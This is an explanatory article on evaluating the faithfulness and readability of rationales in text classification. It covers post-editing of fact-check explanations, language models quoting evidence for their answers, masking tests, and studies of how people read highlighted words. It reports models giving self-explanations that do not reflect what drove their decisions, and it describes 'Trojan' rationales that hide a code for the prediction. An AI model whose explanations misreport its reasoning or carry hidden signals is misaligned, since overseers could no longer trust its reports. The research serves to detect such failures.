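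A sentence can be grammatical and still hard to follow without its neighbours, for instance when it begins with "He". The model can't resolve the pronoun from that sentence alone either. Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing the selected sentence in its context.

### Rewriting a selection phrase by phrase

Another problem is that sentences selected from different parts of a long document may not fit together. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2021) tries to fix this for fact-checking. It uses the long comments that journalists write to justify a verdict on a claim, taken from two datasets, LIAR-PLUS (politics) and PubHealth (health).

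A model first selects six sentences for LIAR-PLUS or five for PubHealth. In the main version, it learned to pick sentences that share many word pairs with the journalist's short justification. The same model also predicts the verdict, but it reads all the comments when it does. So even before any editing, there is no guarantee that the verdict depends only on the selected sentences, as there would be in a selector-predictor system.

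The program then makes 220 attempts to improve the text. In each, it picks an operation and a phrase at random:

- **Insert:** it puts a blank before the phrase, and the language model RoBERTa suggests a word for the blank.
- **Delete:** it removes the phrase.
- **Reorder:** it tries exchanging the phrase with several others and keeps the version that GPT-2, another language model, finds most fluent.

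The program scores the text before and after each edit and accepts the edit if the new score divided by the old one is above a threshold. The threshold is 0.94 for reordering, 0.97 for deletion and 1.10 for insertion. The program can therefore accept a reordering or deletion that slightly lowers the score, but an insertion has to raise it by more than 10%. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2022) explain in the journal version, which has the same title, that they chose these values so that the program would accept similar numbers of each type of edit.

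Afterwards, a grammar checker corrects errors, the program drops sentences that have no verb, and a summarization model called Pegasus paraphrases the result.

### What the editing score measures

The score multiplies five parts, each raised to a power that sets its influence:

score = fluency^1.5 × keywords^1.0 × meaning^1.2 × length^1.4 × names^0.95

- **Fluency** is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the whole text.
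- **Keywords** finds the closest match in the new text for each keyword of the original, and takes the worst of these matches.
- **Meaning** is the similarity between two vectors that represent the original and edited texts as a whole.
- **Length** is higher for shorter texts, although the program rejects anything under 40 tokens.
- **Names** is the number of named people, places and organizations.

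GPT-2 calculates the fluency score by multiplying the probabilities of the words, each given the words before it:

fluency = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Every extra word multiplies this by a number below 1, so long texts tend to score lower than short ones. The more common measure, perplexity, corrects for length, and a lower value means more predictable text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

Suppose GPT-2 gives the words "stole", "iPhone" and "room" probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.002. Their product is 0.00000002. For "He stole an iPhone from the room", the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.01, 0.2, 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.05, with a product of 0.000000005. The fragment's fluency score is therefore four times the sentence's. Perplexity, which is about 368 for the fragment and 15 for the sentence, agrees much better with how people would judge them.

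The program can still improve a fragment by adding words. If inserting "an" (0.2) raises the probability of "iPhone" from 0.001 to 0.01 and changes nothing else, the product doubles. After the powers and the loss for extra length, the overall score rises by a factor of about 1.9, well above the threshold of 1.10. (In practice, the 40-token minimum would rule out such a short text.)

Neither fluency measure tests whether a sentence is true. Both give better scores to text that resembles the language model's training data, where "stole from" may well be more common than "stole in". A rewrite that says he took the phone from the room could therefore score better than the original, which says only that he stole it there.

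### Easier to read, but not clearly more useful

Jolly and colleagues measured readability with Flesch Reading Ease, which depends only on the length of words and sentences. Higher is easier. The journal version by Jolly and colleagues reports it after each step:

| Text | LIAR-PLUS | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Selected sentences | 58.4 | 48.6 |
| After phrase edits | 56.3 | 46.2 |
| After phrase edits and grammar correction | 60.2 | 53.8 |
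| After all steps, including paraphrasing | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| Selected sentences, paraphrased only | 64.4 | 57.3 |

The phrase edits alone made the text slightly harder to read by this measure, and paraphrasing without them gave most of the total gain. The formula is also a poor test of fluency, because "He stole an iPhone in the room" would get the same score with its words in reverse order.

The edited texts kept most of their overlap with the journalists' justifications. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap in individual words, fell from 34.4 to 33.9 for LIAR-PLUS and from 29.9 to 28.4 for PubHealth.

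For the human evaluation, two people per dataset compared the selected sentences with the final version for 40 claims. They saw the claim and its verdict, and ranked the two explanations by these criteria, among others:

- coverage: does it contain the important information for the fact check?
- non-redundancy: is it free of repeated or irrelevant information?
- fluency: is it grammatical, and does it tell a coherent story?

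The first number in each cell is the percentage of cases in which the rater preferred the selected sentences, and the second is the percentage for the edited version. The rest were ties.

| Criterion | LIAR-PLUS, rater 1 | LIAR-PLUS, rater 2 | PubHealth, rater 1 | PubHealth, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 42.5 / 0 | 40 / 5 | 27.5 / 60 | 22.5 / 20 |
| Non-redundancy | 10 / 87.5 | 7.5 / 10 | 10 / 82.5 | 7.5 / 75 |
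| Fluency | 40 / 57.5 | 77.5 / 15 | 35 / 52.5 | 20 / 72.5 |

On PubHealth, both raters found the edited versions more fluent. On LIAR-PLUS, only one rater did, and the other strongly preferred the unedited sentences, though Jolly and colleagues claim that editing improved fluency there too. Both LIAR-PLUS raters also thought that editing had lost important information.

The raters then saw 30 explanations of each kind and judged the claim true or false, or said that the explanation was insufficient. Over both datasets, they matched the correct verdict in 67 of 120 cases with the selected sentences and 60 of 120 with the edited ones. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the more readable text helped people reach the right answer.

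These results come from whole sentences that didn't fit together well. They don't show how well the method would work on scattered words, where a rewriter would have to supply most of the grammar.

### Edits that change the facts

An example from PubHealth shows that an edit can pass the program's checks and still be wrong. The claim is that the media covered up an attack in which Muslim men shot at hikers in California. The selected text reports no evidence of a crime by the "subjects who were detained". After editing and paraphrasing, the text reports no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers", which clears the supposed victims instead of the suspects.

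In another example, an article shared on Facebook claims that COVID-19 may no longer count as an epidemic. The selected sentences mention that article and, separately, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The edited version attributes the definition of an epidemic to the "CDC's page on Facebook". It also omits that deaths were still at the epidemic threshold and likely to rise, which was the best evidence against the claim.

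The editing score is poorly suited to finding such errors. Moving "Facebook" to another sentence leaves the keywords and the number of names unchanged, and may barely affect the similarity between the two texts. Jolly and colleagues write that both edited explanations kept the information needed for the fact check, which is hard to accept in the CDC example.

### What a rewrite adds to "stole iPhone room"

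Suppose a predictor receives "stole iPhone room" and answers "theft", and a program then turns the three words into "He stole an iPhone from the room". The new sentence has four words that the predictor never received. One of them, "from", implies that the phone left the room, which the original sentence doesn't say. The same three words would fit "She stole an iPhone and a room key" just as well.

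The rewritten sentence still agrees with the main evidence, because the source does describe the theft of an iPhone. Anyone with the source can check this and find the mistake about the room. But the claim that these words caused the decision no longer holds, because the predictor had no information about whether the thief was a man or how the room was connected to the theft.

Running the predictor on the new sentence wouldn't restore the guarantee. If the predictor answered "theft" again, we would know that the new sentence is also enough for that answer, but not that the first answer depended on that sentence.

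Developers could instead rewrite every selection before passing it to the predictor, and train the predictor on the rewritten text. The reader would then see exactly what the predictor received. But the rewriter would become another unexplained part of the system, and any fact it invented could affect the prediction.

### Showing the words and the sentence together

A display could show the rewritten sentence and mark the words that the predictor received, as in "He **stole** an **iPhone** from the **room**". The reader gets a normal sentence and can see which words the rewriter added. The incorrect "from" remains, but it isn't marked as evidence.

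Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested something similar with three language models that answer questions about a passage. They used a method called MExGen, which changes parts of the passage to find the sentence and the word that most influence an answer. They then presented the result in four ways:

- a fixed template that names the word
- a template that quotes the sentence
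- a template with both
- a fluent sentence written by GPT-4o-mini from the selected sentence and word

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, was the judge. Given a question and the model's answer, it had to predict how the same model would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the judge's exact-match accuracy over 1,204 pairs of questions.

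| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The rewrite was much less helpful than the quoted sentence, even though it was only about five or six words shorter on average than the template. One likely reason is that the judge's instructions didn't include the passage. A quoted sentence could still contain the answer to the second question, while a rewrite focused on the first could leave it out. In one example, the original sentence says that Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805, but the rewrite keeps only the patent.

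For Llama, quoting a random sentence added 4.5 points, while quoting the sentence MExGen selected added 16.9. So some of the gain comes from seeing any part of the passage, and the rest may reflect both what influenced the model and how much useful information the sentence contained.

Hong and Roth's study doesn't settle whether marking the original words would help someone reading a rewrite, because it paired the word with an original sentence, not a rewritten one, and had no human participants. Adding the word to the quoted sentence lowered the gain for all three models, which seems to count against showing both. But when Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, both versions gained 3.9 points.

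People seem to like fluent rewrites more than the judge's results suggest. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of putting word-importance scores into sentences. People rated explanations written by GPT-3.5 by far the highest, but those explanations didn't represent the scores faithfully. Filled-in templates were faithful by design, but less helpful.

For a short text, the simplest solution may be to mark the selected words in the original, as in "He **stole** an **iPhone** in the **room**". This is as fluent as the source and adds no facts. A reader could still assume that the predictor used the unmarked words, so the display would need a note that the predictor never received them.

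## Large language models asked to quote the words behind their answers

A general-purpose language model can classify a text without a selector or a separate predictor. A user can paste in a case report, ask whether it describes a theft, and then ask for the words that show it. The model might quote "He stole an iPhone". This rationale is fluent without a contiguity penalty or rewriting. Researchers call this kind of rationale a self-explanation.

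A self-explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful. The model reads the whole text before it answers, then writes the quotation with access to both the text and its answer. It could answer "theft" because of the word "iPhone" alone and still quote the whole phrase.

The usual prompts don't ask for the model's reasons. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked models for words or passages that "show evidence for" a label. Someone who knew nothing about the model could follow that instruction just as well.

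### Agreement with people depends on the task

Brandl and Eberle have since extended their study to newer models, and the latest version covers four open models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode off). The models judged whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, whether news articles contained signs of forced labour, and whether statements from Wikipedia supported claims about the climate.

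The prompt for film reviews called for "individual words", up to a maximum number. The prompt for news articles called for "parts of the text", which allowed connected passages. In both tasks, the models had to explain only their correct answers.

Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with human rationales using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of tokens on which the two selections agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how many tokens each selects. If a person marks "stole an iPhone" in the theft sentence, selection A agrees on five of the seven tokens. With p_e at 25/49, κ is 0.42. For selection B, κ is 0.72. Like token F1, κ does not account for gaps.

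| Task | Average tokens per text | Agreement between models and people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, English | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

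Length can't be the only reason for the differences, because all four news tasks draw on the same collection of articles. Overtime and violence have obvious keywords, such as "hours" and "sexual", while abuse of vulnerability often has to be inferred. People also found the climate task hard, and their agreement with each other was only about 0.36.

### A masking test that picks the best order

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words and measured the change in the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative. If a model gives "yes" 0.95 and "no" 0.05, the gap is 0.90. If masking "stole" changes these to 0.60 and 0.40, the gap falls to 0.20. A large early fall suggests the masked words mattered.

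They compared the words the models quoted with human rationales and with two kinds of attribution score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it, until every token has a share. Gradient×Input multiplies each token's representation by the output's sensitivity to that representation.

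Masking the self-quoted words produced the steepest falls, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens masked. In this range, the self-quoted words did at least as well as human rationales. LRP generally did worse than both, though better than Gradient×Input.

But the comparison with LRP is uneven. LRP's attribution scores rank the tokens in advance, without testing the effect of masking each one, whereas a quotation is an unordered set. Brandl and Eberle therefore searched for the quoted and human-marked words whose removal reduced the gap most, and masked those first. With "stole iPhone room", the search would try removing each word and start with the one whose removal reduced the gap most.

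Masking the self-quoted words in random order had a much weaker effect. The result therefore shows that the quotations contained some influential words, but not that the models could identify which ones. The comparison with people is fairer, because the human rationales went through the same search.

### Formatting tokens, and what they imply for readability

Brandl and Eberle then examined the top 5% of tokens from each kind of rationale in the news articles. For the abuse-of-vulnerability task, the table shows the percentage of these that were formatting tokens. The human figures vary between models because the ranking depends on each model's response to masking.

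| Model | Human rationale | Self-quoted | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Mistral | 2.4 | 1.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

LRP often gave high scores to the marker at the start of a model's input, datelines, fragments of web addresses and names of news agencies. The passages the models quoted contained more about the alleged abuse, such as a description of a girl "being raped by her boss".

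Formatting tokens make up 11.8% of the articles. If that figure uses the same counting method, LRP overselects them for three of the models but not for Gemma 3, where the share is about half the average. People and self-quoting models avoid them in every case. Part of the difference between LRP and the quotes comes from the comparison itself, because an opening marker can receive an attribution score but isn't part of the article that people and models quote from.

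A high score for a formatting token is not necessarily a mistake, since the model may need the opening marker to process the text at all. In that case LRP has correctly found something the computation depends on, but the score does not help a reader understand why the article suggests forced labour.

The study did not measure how easy the rationales were to read, and its main comparisons ignore gaps between the selected words. The closest evidence is the share of stop words, common words such as "the" and "of". They made up about 34% to 39% of the tokens in human and self-quoted rationales, close to the 38% in the articles, but only 12% to 25% in the LRP selections. We would expect this if people and models quoted ordinary phrases and LRP picked out separate words.

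The share of stop words in a passage is weak evidence of fluency, because shuffling the words leaves it unchanged. The prompt for news articles also asked for parts of the text, while LRP was not required to select neighbouring tokens. Selecting a contiguous span, as in FRESH, would make an LRP rationale more connected without changing LRP's scores.

### The opposite result in 2024

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that words chosen by attribution scores were usually more faithful than words the model named. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on e-SNLI, FEVER and about 100 short biographies of medical workers, whose occupations the models had to name. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo only in the comparison with human rationales.

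With one prompt, the model chose how many words to list, and with the other, it was told to list as many as people had marked. Since the task was to list words, fluent phrases were not the aim. The attribution methods used attention or gradients and selected as many words as people had marked.

Before any further training, the best attribution method matched the words people marked better than the words the models quoted when prompted did in five of the nine combinations of open model and dataset. On FEVER, the quoted words from all three open models matched people's choices less well than random words did. The random score of 33.9% implies that people marked about a third of the words. A model that returns fewer words than requested loses recall, which may partly explain the low scores.

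The words GPT-4 Turbo quoted when prompted had the highest agreement on every dataset, with F1 scores of 52.5% on e-SNLI, 43.2% on FEVER and 60.8% on the biographies. No attribution method applied to an open model matched these scores, even after further training. Poor agreement was therefore partly a weakness of the smaller models rather than of prompting in general.

To measure faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the chosen words and counted how often the model's label changed. On e-SNLI, this test failed at first. The three open models were right only 31% to 38% of the time, about as often as guessing among three labels, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. Masking every word of the input changed none of Mistral's labels, so no choice of words could have scored as faithful.

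Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on texts with correct labels but no human rationales. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed afterwards. Input×Gradient is another name for Gradient×Input.

| Dataset and model | Prompted words | Input×Gradient | Random words | Human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 16.3 | 41.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
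| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 33.0 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 7.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| FEVER, Llama 2 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| FEVER, Llama 3 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 | 18.0 |
| Biographies, Mistral | 8.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 14.2 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

Input×Gradient beats the prompted words in all nine rows. The human rationales do too, which is more surprising because the people who marked them knew nothing about these models. On e-SNLI, the words selected by Mistral and Llama 3 changed fewer labels than random words did.

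When prompted for the words behind their answers, models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so this method could mask fewer words than the others. Its low figures therefore reflect both poor word choices and failures to follow the instructions, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Fine-tuning also widened the gap between attribution and prompting in agreement with people. For Llama 3 on e-SNLI, agreement rose from 44.6% to 49.2% with Input×Gradient but fell from 43.1% to 30.0% with prompting. Attribution scores are computed from the classification itself, so they can improve with it. Naming important words is a separate task that the fine-tuning didn't teach, and it may have made the model worse at it.

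The biographies are the best test of the original models, since all three already classified at least 83% of them correctly. Masking the words that Llama 3 quoted changed 36.9% of its labels, while masking those chosen by the best attribution method changed 28.8%, a difference of about nine biographies. For Mistral and Llama 2, attribution clearly did better. The conclusion that attribution is more faithful therefore holds for every fine-tuned model in the study, but not for every original model.

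The two studies' results differ partly because their tests differed. Fayyaz and colleagues masked each set of words all at once, without searching for the best order, and included wrong predictions. Brandl and Eberle searched for the best order, looked only at correct predictions, and let LRP assign importance to tokens outside the article. Neither study settles which kind of rationale is more faithful in general, and both are open to the objection that masked text differs from a model's usual input.

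### Whole passages quoted by newer models

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, asked two newer models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, to predict from a clinical trial's registered plan whether the trial would be completed or stop early. Each model supported its prediction with up to five quotations from the plan. Shen deleted the quoted passages from 250 plans and compared the change in the prediction with the change after deleting the same number of random passages of the same length. Random passages are a fair baseline for connected text, unlike random single words.

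For deepseek-v4-flash, deleting the quotations changed the prediction 1.4 times as much as deleting random passages. For GPT-5.6-terra, the ratio was 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean the quotations mattered no more than random text. For 37% of the plans, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability when all the passages it had quoted were deleted. The ratios were higher, between 1.8 and 1.9, on a second task, which was to estimate the number of participants.

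These low ratios may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. The two models scored only 61% and 63% on trial completion, where guessing gives 50%, so the plans may contain little evidence that either model can use. An unchanged probability can also mean that the plan contained the same evidence twice. Shen also compared the models with his own method, which reached a ratio of 2.6 on trial completion but did no better than the models on the second task.

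Fluent quotations can also cover too much. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) had models highlight the passages of a document that were relevant to a search. In one collection, Llama 3.1 8B highlighted more than half of the document in about 81% of cases. A selection that long hardly narrows down the reasons. GPT-4.1-mini was more precise.

The evidence covers few current models. The two studies of single words and short passages tested no open model above 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 ran without its thinking mode. None of the three deletion studies tested a Claude or Gemini model or had people rate the quotations for readability.

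### Copied correctly is not the same as used

Between 16% and 19% of the quotations in Shen's study could not be found in the plans. Several groups are working on this problem, and some call an accurate quotation "faithful". Signé (2026, *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) restricts the model's output so that any passage marked as a quotation must appear word for word in the source. With existing methods, the rate of exact extraction fell below 40% in technical fields.

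*EviGen* (2026) uses a looser rule in the first stage of its faithfulness evaluation. It accepts a quotation from a clinical note even if roughly 5% to 10% of the characters differ. A quotation of a long sentence could therefore omit the word "not" and still be accepted.

Both checks are useful, but they only compare the quotation with the source and don't test whether the quoted words influenced the model's decision. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes a similar point about citations, that a cited document can support a claim even if the model didn't use the document to produce it.

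Other results are more favourable to self-explanations, though they don't involve quotations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Such gains can also come from general information about the task. When Hong and Roth gave their judge Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose by 24.0 points at predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points at predicting other models, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3.

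*Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested whether models work out the source of an answer after giving it. A model read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The experimenters then removed the document but kept the model's stored processing of the question and answer, and asked where the answer had come from. Across four OLMo and Qwen3 models, removing the document never changed the source they reported. Some record of the source may therefore survive in the stored processing, since the models were evidently not just comparing the answer with the remaining text. But naming a source is easier than identifying the words that decided an answer.

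### Testing a fluent quotation

A quotation such as "He stole an iPhone" therefore needs a test that involves the model's answer:

1. Search the source for the exact words. A deletion test can't assess a quotation that isn't there.
2. Delete the quotation, ask the original question again, and compare the change with the effect of deleting random passages of the same length.
3. Change the evidence but keep the text natural, as in the earlier example that replaced "stole" with "bought".

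The second step can reject a faithful quotation if the text repeats the evidence elsewhere, so the third step should change every mention. The question's wording must also stay the same throughout. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can affect how well a model performs, and argues that existing faithfulness tests rarely measure this effect separately.

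Developers could also train models to give better self-explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains them to name the one word that an attribution method ranks as most influential. The resulting explanations can only be as good as the attribution scores, and because each is a single word, such as "iPhone", they lack fluency.

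A stricter option is to send only the quotation to the model in a new conversation and use the second answer as the classification. This restores FRESH's guarantee for the second answer, but the first would remain unexplained.

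## The dispute over whether readability should count

Readability may be worth having even though a readable rationale can be unfaithful. Some researchers want to keep readability out of any faithfulness score, while others think a faithful explanation has failed if its readers misunderstand it. Still others treat readability as a separate requirement whose importance depends on who uses the explanation and why.

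The terms make the dispute harder to follow. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates plausibility from faithfulness but counts both persuasiveness and understandability as plausibility. A rationale such as "in the room" is easy to understand but would persuade nobody, so an argument against rewarding persuasive explanations is not necessarily an argument against rewarding readable ones.

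### What happens when people's approval is the target

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or capacity to take in information. By this definition, even shortening an explanation to make it easier to follow is persuasive.

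Herman worries that people trust and understand a model better when it matches what they expect. If their own idea of the task is wrong, explanations that resemble their mistake can score well in user tests. Publication makes this worse, because methods that please users get published and other researchers build on them. A whole field could adapt to human biases without anyone intending it. Herman argues for this risk without experimental evidence, and Jacovi and Goldberg later listed Herman's paper as withdrawn.

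*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* uses a hypothetical film review to show how this could happen with selected rationales. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the selector classifies the review as negative mainly because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so a selector trained to imitate human rationales will select "disappointed" instead, and the predictor will also predict "negative". Anyone who sees the rationale will think the system made an innocent mistake about one word, when it was actually biased against a country.

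An unreadable rationale can also be correct. If a classifier relies on commas, a rationale made of commas accurately reports that, and a readability score would penalize the explanation for a fault in the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to scores based on human knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model. For the opposite error, it gives the example of an edge detector, which only traces the outlines in an image but can produce a plausible "explanation" of a classifier without using any information about it. According to a review of evaluation methods, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), other researchers have argued that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable only tests how accurate the classifier is.

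This doesn't mean that strange rationales are usually right. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable explanation can come from a flaw in the model or in the explanation method. A rationale full of commas is a reason to investigate, using a test that doesn't depend on how the rationale looks.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human judgements or correct answers, since a model's mistakes need explaining too. Using experts doesn't remove the problem with human judgement, because even experts trusted explanations too much in a study they cite.

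These arguments are convincing for faithfulness scores, but they don't show that readability is unimportant. Most of them are about persuasion, and people can rate how easily they understand a rationale without saying whether they agree with it. Readability and persuasiveness aren't fully independent, though. In the FRESH study, connected text made workers more confident on MultiRC but not reliably more accurate. An explanation nobody can use can also get a top score if the scoring ignores readers. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that an explanation has to be intelligible to be useful, which is compatible with measuring faithfulness separately.

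### What readers assume about highlighted words

Jacovi and Goldberg themselves came to think that faithfulness is not enough. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they point out that readers make assumptions about why words are highlighted. Readers may assume the highlight is a summary that the system made before the decision, containing everything the decision depended on. Or they may assume it is evidence that the system picked afterwards, in which case other words could have mattered too. Someone who mistakes evidence for a summary will wrongly conclude that the rest of the text did not affect the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation "aligned" if the system works the way readers assume.

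Trojan explanations, such as the punctuation code for beer reviews, are an extreme failure of alignment. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for hidden information in real systems by trying to recover each system's prediction from the mask alone, without the words. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, they succeeded 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' system and 54.2% of the time for FRESH. So the positions of the selected words carry some information about the prediction. The predictor may not use this information, and part of the pattern could arise without any hidden code, for instance if the verdict tends to come later in negative reviews.

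Jacovi and Goldberg reject the solution of requiring plausible highlights, even though it would rule out a comma as the reason for a decision, because users want to understand the decision rather than be persuaded that it is right. When the model is wrong, a system that aims to persuade them is closer to lying than to making a mistake.

Some recent frameworks still include plausibility as a criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) requires explanations to align with human expectations, partly to make people more likely to accept them. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) acknowledges that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception, but keeps the criterion so that evaluators can mark down a justification with implausible evidence. The criterion makes sense for judging whether a justification is a good argument, but less sense for judging a report about a model, because a report that correctly identified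 an absurd cue would lose marks.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution is to change the order of the steps, so that readers can safely treat the highlight as evidence:

1. **Predict:** the predictor reads the full text x and gives an answer, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. **Select:** the selector picks a mask h, which leaves the selected words h ⊙ x.
3. **Verify:** the predictor reads only those words. The system accepts the mask only if the answer is the same, m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

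For the theft sentence, the predictor would assign the label "theft" from all seven words. If the selector then picked "stole iPhone" and the predictor still gave "theft", the rationale would pass. Because the predictor has already labeled the sentence, the selector can't secretly determine the label, and the rationale can't make the system less accurate. By contrast, Jacovi and Goldberg calculate from earlier results that error on Movies rose by 20% when FRESH replaced a full-text classifier, and by 160% when Lei and colleagues' system did.

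This approach gives up the guarantee that FRESH offers. A reader who sees "stole iPhone" knows that those words are enough to produce the answer, but can't rule out that "He" influenced the original decision.

The verification step is also easy to pass. It would accept "did", the only word left of the Tesla question after input reduction. Jacovi and Goldberg fine-tune their predictor on randomly selected words as well as full texts, which should make such cases less common. But they acknowledge that a verified rationale may be trivial, such as "nice" for the mixed product review.

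To find more meaningful evidence, they use the idea that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The user names the label they expected, ĉ, and marks some words h that seem to support it. If the predictor doesn't answer ĉ when it reads those words, the user learns that the model disagrees about this evidence. If it does answer ĉ, the system looks for the fewest extra words, h_Δ, that bring back the original answer c:

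h_c = the shortest h + h_Δ for which h_Δ is not empty and m_p(h_c ⊙ x) = c

One of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples is a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones that might reduce the company's earnings. The model classified it as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model classified the story correctly, but adding just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the error. A more readable phrase from the headline would have hidden that a single word could do this. But Jacovi and Goldberg give only examples, and they didn't test whether users understand such explanations better.

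### People misread highlights even in fluent sentences

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people take from a heat map what it is meant to convey. In the first study, 50 crowd workers each saw 150 short sentences from reviews. Each word had a red background, and a darker red was meant to mark a more important word, but the shades were random. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If they had relied on the colour alone, nothing else about the word should have affected their ratings.

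Two further studies used another language and real importance scores. The last column lists every factor that had a statistically significant effect, apart from the colour itself.

| Study | Workers | Ratings | What else affected the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews, random colours | 50 | 7,500 | word length, sentence length, how far into the study, positive or negative meaning, rank of the colour within the sentence |
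| German fact checking, random colours | 25 | 3,750 | word length, sentence length, how far into the study, position in the sentence, capital letters, grammatical role |
| English reviews, real scores | 60 | 9,000, over three kinds of display | word length, word frequency, rank of the colour within the sentence |

Word length mattered in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose at first because longer words have a larger coloured area. The effect of meaning suggests that workers partly rated words by how important they themselves found them, which was not what they were asked. One worker gave a full stop only 3 out of 7, despite its red colour, because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. If the model had relied on the full stop, the heat map would have been right and the worker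 would have misunderstood it.

These distortions were small compared with the effect of colour. In the first study, the F statistic was 729 for colour and at most 4.4 for any other single factor. F measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size, but ratings also varied far more with colour than with any other factor. In the German study, writing a word entirely in capitals raised its rating by about one point out of seven, although this estimate is very uncertain, and a capital first letter raised it by about a quarter of a point.

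In a related study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word affects how people judge the next. They collected ratings from 100 workers on 150 sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they didn't. These effects were again small, and they took a different form when the colours came from real importance scores.

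The extra words in contiguous rationales may not be neutral. For example, highlighting "an" next to "iPhone" could change how important "iPhone" seems. This still needs testing, because the study used shades of colour rather than on-or-off highlights.

Both studies are good evidence that researchers should test what people conclude from an explanation, but weak evidence for preferring connected rationales, because every worker saw whole sentences and so the distortions occurred in fluent text.

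### A developer, a clerk and a defendant

Readability may matter more for some users than for others. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework with medical examples, recommends assessing plausibility and faithfulness separately, then asking whether the explanation helps with the user's task. For a doctor judging breast density from an X-ray, for example, a useful explanation should point to the dense tissue.

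A developer looking for this fault would see the pattern after a few rationales that contain only "iPhone", but would miss it in rationales like "He stole an iPhone". Readability still has some value, since the developer has to notice the pattern, but it shouldn't affect which words the system selects.

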